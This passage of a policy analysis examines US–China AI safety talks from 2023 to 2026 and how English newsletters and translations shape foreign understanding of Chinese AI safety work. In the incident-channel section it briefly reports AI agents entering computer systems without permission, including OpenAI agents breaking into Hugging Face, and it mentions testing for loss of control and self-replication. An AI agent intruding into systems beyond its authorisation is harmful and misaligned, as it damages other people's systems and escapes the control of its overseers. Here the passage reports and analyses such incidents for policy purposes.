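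Concordia AI can describe Chinese opinion on both points, but it cannot answer the first on behalf of China because none of its staff could order DeepSeek or Alibaba to delay a model. The visit was still more than an academic exchange, because the audience included people who build frontier models and Concordia AI can take their questions back to the standards committees and Chinese laboratories it works with. Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Anthropic did not answer Politico's request for comment. Maxwell's account mentions no agreement or planned joint project.

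Political conditions were poor for such contacts. In the same week, the United States and nine allies signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China. The Treasury and the White House science office had reportedly discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican lawmakers, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had reportedly opened an investigation into the companies that use these models.

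All of this concerned technology and supply chains, and none of it was a reaction to Concordia AI. But a company that already has to explain why it uses a Chinese model may become more cautious about inviting a Beijing organisation to brief its engineers. Both sides would lose from that, since such a briefing doesn't require anyone to hand over code, chips or model weights.

### Official talks in 2023 and 2024

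Xi and President Biden discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between Beijing and Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The leaders authorised a diplomatic effort, and officials met in Switzerland in May 2024.

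The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation. Sheehan lists the other participants as the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission. As he remembers it, the American side came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that the talks went badly. The Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

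That is an American interpretation. The Chinese response also had a simpler cause. The United States was asking China to discuss a future danger while restricting chips China needed at the time. A delegation led by specialists in relations with America would naturally raise the larger grievance. Sheehan thinks the foreign ministry's arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's AI work, would lead such a delegation better.

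Six months after the failed talks in Switzerland, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement was valuable as a precedent, though neither government had to give up much and it did not cover civilian AI development. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

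### The return to official talks in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the American position in spring 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that American and Chinese officials worried about the model's ability to break into computer systems and quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. Some Washington experts were still doubtful. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance with China.

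| Date | Meeting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators in the United States | First exchange on AI under Trump |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi at the White House | A formal dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Reported understanding on human control of military AI |
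| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the next AI session | Sharing of test methods on the American agenda |

Olcott and colleagues report that there were no official talks on the subject for four months after the Beijing summit. The CAC, which writes most of China's AI rules, did meet an American commerce official, Bill Guidera, in July, but they discussed intellectual property. On the sidelines of a regional ministerial meeting in Chengdu, Guidera complained about Chinese distillation of American models, and Chinese officials rejected the accusation as baseless.

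He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent finally discussed AI in September, during wider trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the official Chinese account in China Daily, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported similar praise from Bessent. Such praise is routine before a summit, and the incident channel and the promise of another round were better evidence of progress.

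Accounts differ on which meeting was the first. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September exchange as the two countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the earlier talks in Switzerland. The American government instead counts from a new mechanism it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and said the first session would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). A headline about the "first US–China AI talks" could therefore mean any of these meetings.

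### The session due in November

Beijing said little about the date at first. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming it (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026). The foreign ministry had led the talks in 2024, so her answer suggests that it was no longer in charge.

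Bessent described Washington's aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the September summit he had also mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

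The Taiwanese daily United Daily News then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the session and were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the session as scheduled for November in his Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Both texts are evidence that a session was planned, but neither establishes that the officials met or what they agreed.

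Abiri wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's interest in testing but goes further, because two governments can compare test methods without requiring their companies to act on the results. A shared view of what developers must do would bring the discussion back to domestic law, and Chinese law requires tests mainly for public services and forbidden content.

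### What an incident channel would need

Neither government has published the rules of the new channel. American specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described what it would take to make one work. Their suggestions can be put together as a sequence:

1. A company discovers a serious incident, for example an agent that has entered a foreign computer system without permission.
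2. Domestic rules oblige the company to tell its own government.
3. That government compares the incident with a threshold that both countries have agreed.
4. Technical staff inform their counterparts abroad.
5. If the incident touches nuclear command or similarly critical systems, the message goes quickly to both leaders.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, stressed the second and third steps. China is not ready for the second step because TC260's incident guide is voluntary and does not clearly cover an escaped AI agent.

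The threshold would also be hard to set. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, expected the governments to focus on incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. That would keep trivial alerts out of the channel, but it might also exclude the most useful warnings. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they injured nobody, but the incident revealed a danger that every developer of agents needed to know about.

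Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, since the other side might otherwise mistake it for an attack, but no reason to announce its own attack. Victims may not believe a claim that an intrusion was accidental. Triolo added that the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they shared through it. An honest account of how an agent escaped might teach the other side how to break into the same systems.

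Triolo suggested that existing AI safety institutions could employ the technical staff. CAISI could do this on the American side. Its Chinese counterpart would be CnAISDA, but a university-based network is a poor choice for handling urgent alerts that may come at any hour. CNCERT, China's computer emergency centre, looks better suited because it already handles cyber incidents. CnAISDA's members could help with the slower task of comparing test methods.

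Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both governments reluctant to accept limits. He still saw some value in the talks as a way to understand the risks and build confidence.

### The reported understanding in Shenzhen

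Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. That would go considerably further than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but the content of the new agreement is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone selecting a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation.

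No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. In the Chinese account quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but much more general. Trump said both men favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

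An oral understanding without definitions gives commanders no instructions and inspectors nothing to check. It can still be useful if the dialogue leads to a written version. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a written sentence from that meeting would be more useful than Bessent's recollection of a conversation.

On 16 November, in the same week, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The dispute over chip restrictions had earlier taken over the talks in Switzerland. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. So far the two issues have stayed separate, which is an improvement on 2024.

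### Do the people who talk to Americans have power at home?

Sheehan observed in his guide to Chinese AI policy that the people best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power in the system, while those with power often lack the experience or desire to do so. The channels described above offer a rough test of this observation.

| Person or body | Contact with Americans | Authority over AI in China |
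| --- | --- | --- |
| CnAISDA's experts | Frequent, including private dialogues | Advice to officials |
| Concordia AI | Frequent, including visits to companies | A seat on a standards group |
| Foreign ministry | Led the 2024 talks | Leads AI diplomacy but writes few domestic rules |
| CAC | Occasional; met a US official in July 2026 | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules |
| He Lifeng | Regular, through trade talks with Bessent | Politburo member and vice premier with an economic portfolio |

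The first four rows support him. The CAC had much contact in the early 2010s with American technology companies, which then still hoped to enter China, but Sheehan knows of little experience it has had discussing technical questions with foreign officials. Its meeting in Chengdu, which led to an argument, is a single case.

He Lifeng is the exception, because he has both rank and long experience negotiating with Americans. Sheehan had named him as Bessent's most logical counterpart months before the September talks. But He and Bessent are both economic officials, and neither is likely to judge for himself whether a test for self-replication is any good. They need technical advisers, which could give the experts in the first two rows more influence than they have had, if someone invites them to take part.

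The rank of the Chinese representative also depends on the invitation. China sent a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley in 2023, after what its leaders regarded as a last-minute invitation. The Paris invitation came early and at leader level, and China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member. Chinese delegates' apparent lack of power may therefore be partly due to how foreign hosts invited China.

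A scientist without government office can explain a test method well, perhaps more frankly than a minister, but only an official like He can promise that China will report an escaped agent. Even then, he would need the CAC to make Chinese companies report the escape first.

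## Newsletters, translations and foreign analysts

Foreign readers who don't know Chinese mostly learn about Chinese AI safety work from about ten English-language newsletters, translation projects and research groups. Some have small audiences. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, has advertised "over 1,000 subscribers", and Reletter's directory entry *ChinAI Newsletter* lists hundreds of paying subscribers for Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. Journalists, think tanks and other newsletters repeat what these outlets publish, so what one editor chooses to cover can reach many more people than subscribe.

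### From a Chinese PDF to an English summary

The long AI safety report that CAICT published in November 2025, which ranked loss of control below chatbot data leaks, took a typical route:

1. CAICT released the report in Chinese on 24 November.
2. Two newsletters picked it out from everything else that Chinese institutions had published. Concordia AI looks for news about extreme risks, while ChinAI's readers vote on what Ding should cover.
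3. The writers condensed it into a page or two of English. Ding also linked to a translation.
4. They explained what they thought it showed about Chinese policy and testing.
5. Other people could then cite the English version without opening the Chinese one.

If the writers leave something out at the third step, it is unlikely to come back unless somebody opens the original file.

A newsletter's views can spread widely when others reuse them. The issue of AI Safety in China that covered the CAICT report also listed recent press mentions of Concordia AI. Nature had drawn on Concordia AI's staff for an explainer and a news story and had cited the organization in an editorial, and the South China Morning Post had covered its risk monitor twice. Newsletters also rely on each other. Sheehan, for example, refers readers to the China AI Bulletin for more on the standards group WG9.

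### Who runs the outlets

| Outlet | Who runs it | What it mainly offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety in China | Concordia AI, Beijing | Summaries and analysis of safety news |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding, George Washington University | Translations of Chinese writing, roughly weekly |
| China AI Bulletin | Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit | Fortnightly briefings |
| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider | Interviews and original analysis |
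| Geopolitechs | An analyst who writes in the first person | Commentary with translated official notices |
| DigiChina | Stanford University | Translations and expert forums |
| CSET | Georgetown University, Washington | Translations of standards and policy documents |
| China AI Initiative | Carnegie Endowment, Washington | Long analyses |
| Matt Sheehan's newsletter | Matt Sheehan, who also works at Carnegie | Guides to institutions and policy |
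| Trivium China | A commercial advisory firm | Daily technology briefings and a podcast |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) says that the newsletter focuses on extreme risks from frontier models. Most items have a background section, a summary and a section on implications, which helps readers tell a document's contents from Concordia AI's opinion of them. Concordia AI originally planned an issue every two weeks, aimed for monthly issues in 2025, and published two issues each in September and October 2026. The first issue also says that no government or political group funds Concordia AI, which does not rule out funding from AI companies or foundations.

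Ding says on the podcast page of his *ChinAI Newsletter* that he is betting that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese. He translates government and think-tank documents as well as newspapers and blogs. Everyone gets the same issues, and readers who can afford it pay voluntarily. Readers also vote, and their choices can be unpredictable. In January 2026 they chose a CAICT white paper over the piece Ding had hoped would win, an article on people who resist AI.

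The China AI Bulletin covers government filings, standards, laboratory releases and industry news. Safe AI Forum, which works to help countries cooperate on extreme AI risks, publishes it and introduced it in *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*. The bulletin covers chips and trade restrictions as well as safety, so its readers are more likely to see the economic pressures on Chinese developers. Each issue starts with a summary that takes at most a minute to read.

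The universities and think tanks usually spend longer on each document. Carnegie's China researchers combine Chinese sources with fieldwork and data. CSET translates whole documents, including China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. DigiChina adds expert commentary to its translations and also writes for policymakers. With another Stanford institute, it published a brief on Chinese open-weight models, *Beyond DeepSeek*, in which Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urged officials to base policy on how people actually use the models.

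The newsletter list *Recommended by AISafety.com* describes ChinaTalk as a mix of analysis and interviews with thinkers and policymakers. Interviews can convey more uncertainty than a headline about a new document. In May 2026, a speaker on ChinaTalk said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that officials hadn't made up their minds about it.

Trivium China writes for businesses and investors, who need to know what Beijing will probably do next. Its short briefings often give one firm conclusion. After Xi's July 2026 speech, Trivium China (2026) told readers that China would not walk away from open source. Graham Webster of DigiChina was less certain. Trivium also charges for much of its work. Non-subscribers could read only the headline and opening of its article *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), which did not include the conditions.

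### One CAICT report in two newsletters

Concordia AI covered the November 2025 report soon after it came out. Ding covered it several months later, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. His readers had voted for CAICT's announcement of new tests, but it had few details, so he turned to the older report. He described a 40-page PDF and Concordia AI counted 58 pages, but they were almost certainly reading the same report, because both reported the same ratings for the same 15 coding models.

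| | AI Safety in China | ChinAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main choices | How CAICT ranks risks, frontier risks, coding-model tests, differences between Chinese and foreign benchmarks | Coding-model tests, faults in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model's weakness under attack |
| English for anquan | "Safety" for the report, both "safety" and "security" for the coding tests | Mostly "safety/security" |
| Left out | The DeepSeek R1 findings; the fact that CAICT hid most models' names | The ranking of risks; CAICT's section on loss of control |
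| Warning to readers | The report says nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Ding had read only half of it |

Both summaries are accurate, but they leave different impressions of CAICT. Concordia AI's omissions included an R1 finding about sensitive content in the model's reasoning, which CAICT called a content security risk. Without that finding, CAICT looks more like a Western safety institute than it is. Ding included the finding but left out the ranking of loss of control, so his readers could think CAICT pays less attention to extreme risks than it does.

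Ding's "safety/security" is clumsy, but it reminds readers that the Chinese word covers both. Concordia AI's "safety" reads more naturally, but readers could easily assume that all 58 pages are about the risks the newsletter usually covers.

Someone searching in English could also confuse this report with a second CAICT report, which ChinAI covers in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding's English titles for the two differ only by the word "governance", and both reports give results for 15 models. The November report tested coding models for faults and misuse, while the second includes a test of how often models make things up. Readers can tell them apart by the Chinese title page of the second report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which is dated January 2026.

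### What an editor's selection hides

All six key takeaways in Concordia AI's issue on the CAICT report were about AI risks or ways to control them. Between 17 November and 29 December 2025, Ding published five issues of ChinAI, mainly about the start-up MiniMax, an AI English tutor, a protocol that connects models to tools, cloud computing and how AI had changed scientists' work. Neither newsletter measures how common discussion of AI dangers is in China, and someone who read only one of them that winter might think that Chinese institutions discuss the subject constantly, if they read Concordia AI, or hardly at all, if they read ChinAI.

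Coverage of the July 2026 World AI Conference varied just as much. AI Safety in China published a special edition on the main safety news, from Xi's speech to cybersecurity. In the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin began with the shortage of computing power, which he thought Chinese laboratories had learned to manage, and then turned to their complaints about export controls. Safety was one of several later topics. A new newsletter, AI Under Heaven, called the conference a "shopfront" where China presents its products and governance ideas in a form that foreigners can understand. If so, visitors would hear more about international safety there than in an ordinary week in Chinese politics.

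Concordia AI is open about its focus on extreme risks, which is fair to readers. But readers who know about this focus still can't tell what Concordia AI leaves out, so the best way to compensate is to read a second outlet with different interests.

### Treating expert opinion as state policy

Concordia AI headlined one item in its newsletter's first issue "First preview of China's AI Law released". Readers who stopped there would have expected a law to follow soon. Below the headline, Concordia AI explained that scholars without government authority had written the draft, and it added in a footnote that CASS, the academy behind it, was prominent but not generally considered a key influence on AI policy.

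CAICT's texts are harder to classify because the institute belongs to the industry ministry. AI Safety in China introduces it as a key think tank under the ministry and describes its role in standards and testing. This is more useful than "China says" because readers learn that CAICT is close to power but can't issue rules. In their *China x AI Reference list* (2025), Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues likewise advise caution about any claim that "China does X", since even the party-state consists of many bodies and people with different aims.

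Concordia AI also explained the authority of an arms control white paper published in the same week as the CAICT report. It said this appeared to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have civilian and military uses. Concordia AI pointed out that China had just helped host a workshop on the subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and suggested that China may have wanted to draw attention to the workshop rather than express a sudden new worry.

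News reports about closed meetings need the same care. In July 2026, when American readers were worried that China would stop releasing open models, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* separated the evidence by type. There were reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars, but no published regulation. That was correct at the time, but two ministries published draft controls in October, so later readers need to check the article's date.

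### A few translators and a lasting mistake

The same few people worked on many of the English sources. Concordia AI led the translation of the first model AI law for DigiChina. Gabriel Wagner, a main author of AI Safety in China, helped compile the reference list, which recommends several of Concordia AI's publications. Saad Siddiqui, another of the list's compilers, had compared two versions of the model law for ChinAI. Ding and Concordia AI's Jason Zhou commented on drafts of the list.

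The newsletter writers, translators and foreign analysts know the subject and save others a lot of work. But three English sources that agree about a Chinese document may all depend on one translation, or on people who have already discussed it with each other.

In 2025, Ding mistakenly wrote that CAICT's safety benchmark had shrunk. He repeated the claim in January 2026 and corrected it a couple of months later. By then, the reference list had been recommending the original post since June 2025. Ding deserves credit for correcting himself in public, but readers who find the original post through a link may never see the correction in a later issue.

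Translations can also be outdated or incomplete. According to the reference list, CSET's English translation of the generative AI standard was of an early draft that differed from the final text. The AGORA database has an English copy of TC260's first framework, but its maintainers warn that AGORA's texts may omit footnotes and tables, and they refer readers to the official version.

A change in English wording can suggest a policy change that didn't happen. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* noted that the official English text of the 2024 Party plenum used the word "safety" for AI, while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". Both words translate *anquan*. The new choice may reflect how Beijing wants foreigners to read the text, but it is weak evidence that officials had started to worry about different risks.

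Some outlets publish enough material for readers to check their claims. Geopolitechs followed its commentary on TC260's second framework with a translation of the CAC's notice and links to both editions, so readers can catch errors such as its miscount of the first edition's risk classes. Geopolitechs also predicted that the planned World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That prediction was a guess, and the notice doesn't cover it.

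When CnAISDA first appeared, DigiChina acknowledged how little was known about it. It reported finding an older website with the same Chinese name, but did not guess who had made the site. It also reported that, according to experts in Beijing, China had still not announced an institute in early November 2024. DigiChina also asks several specialists to interpret the same text, as in its *Forum* on Xi's speech in Shanghai. This shows where they disagree, although they may still share sources.

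### Writers who take part in the field

Many of the people who explain Chinese AI safety to foreigners are also trying to influence it. Scott Singer of Carnegie organises unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, according to his biography on the page by Sheehan and Singer. Safe AI Forum, which exists to promote cooperation, says the opinions in its bulletin are those of the individual authors. Trivium sells advice on Chinese policy, so it has a reason to be right but also to make that policy seem important.

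Of the groups that report on this field, Concordia AI is the most involved in it. It told readers of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that one issue in 2025 was late partly because staff were at the Paris AI summit. Concordia staff also contributed to Shanghai AI Laboratory's first study of frontier risks, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and the newsletter covers the laboratory's research.

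This involvement also gives the writers information that documents don't contain. Much of what foreigners know about the argument over who would control CnAISDA comes from Sheehan's conversations. He asks readers who know more to correct him. Concordia AI ends many issues with a list of its own events, papers and media appearances, which lets readers find most of the connections. Mentioning each connection next to the item it affects would help more.

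### Foreign safety writing in Chinese

Foreign ideas about AI safety also reach Chinese researchers and officials, often through their reading. In 2021 the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who sat on a committee that advises on national AI policy, published an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence. They based their summary of possible remedies on Superintelligence, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and cited the American paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety. Ding noticed that CAICT's second report included the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten security weaknesses in language models. He had already seen the list in a report by Tencent's research institute.

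Conferences are a more direct route. In June 2023, Concordia AI co-hosted a day of talks on safety and alignment at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Chinese researchers to help with work on alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why he thought superintelligence might come sooner than he had expected.

Chinese and foreign experts also write together. Zeng Yi led the 2025 report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and it appeared under the name of a Chinese body, the World Internet Conference. Its contributors included people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom, as well as John Yeoh of the Cloud Security Alliance, so calling it "a Chinese report" would be misleading.

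This exchange means that foreigners sometimes hear their own ideas repeated back to them, as with the chess game on CAICT's slides. An English-language YouTube channel covered the match, and Ding translated CAICT's account of it back into English. Someone who read about it only in ChinAI might mistake it for evidence found by Chinese testers. Similarly, a Chinese scholar who cites Western warnings about superintelligence shows that the warnings have reached China, but adds no new evidence that they are right.

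### How much weight does a document carry?

Readers without Chinese can still check most of what they need to know:

1. Find the body that issued the document. The CAC's notice calls the second framework a "technical document" of TC260, which ranks well below a regulation. CAICT's second report asks anyone who uses its text or opinions to credit CAICT, so the opinions don't commit the industry ministry.
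2. Look for a duty. A binding rule identifies who must do something, and usually when and what happens if they don't. A text that only "encourages" or "explores" gives a regulator little to enforce.
3. Check whether the text is final. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required training data and output to be true and accurate, but the CAC dropped that requirement in July.
4. Work out who the audience is. An official English translation is weak evidence that a text is mainly for foreigners. The place of release and later use inside China are better clues.
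5. See what happened next. A document matters more if a standard, a test or a budget follows from it.
6. Open the original. Machine translation makes mistakes, but it is usually good enough to confirm a title, a date and the name of the issuer, and a search for 安全 will find the passages about safety or security.
7. Trace agreement back to its source. Two articles that use the same translation count as one.

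The table applies the first two checks to documents of very different rank and adds what each is best evidence of.

| Document | Issuer | Binding on developers? | Best evidence of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | CAC and other agencies | Yes | What public chatbots must do |
| Arms control white paper, 2025 | State Council Information Office | No | China's diplomatic position |
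| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT | No | Which standards may come next |
| AI safety report, November 2025 | CAICT | No | What a state testing body considers urgent |
| Model AI Law | Scholars led by CASS | No | What some legal experts want |

A document from a high-ranking issuer can still be unimportant for some questions. The white paper comes from the central government, but it doesn't cover which tests a laboratory should run before it releases a model. CAICT ranks much lower, but its report is more useful for that purpose because CAICT runs tests itself and added loss of control to its benchmark less than three months after the report came out.
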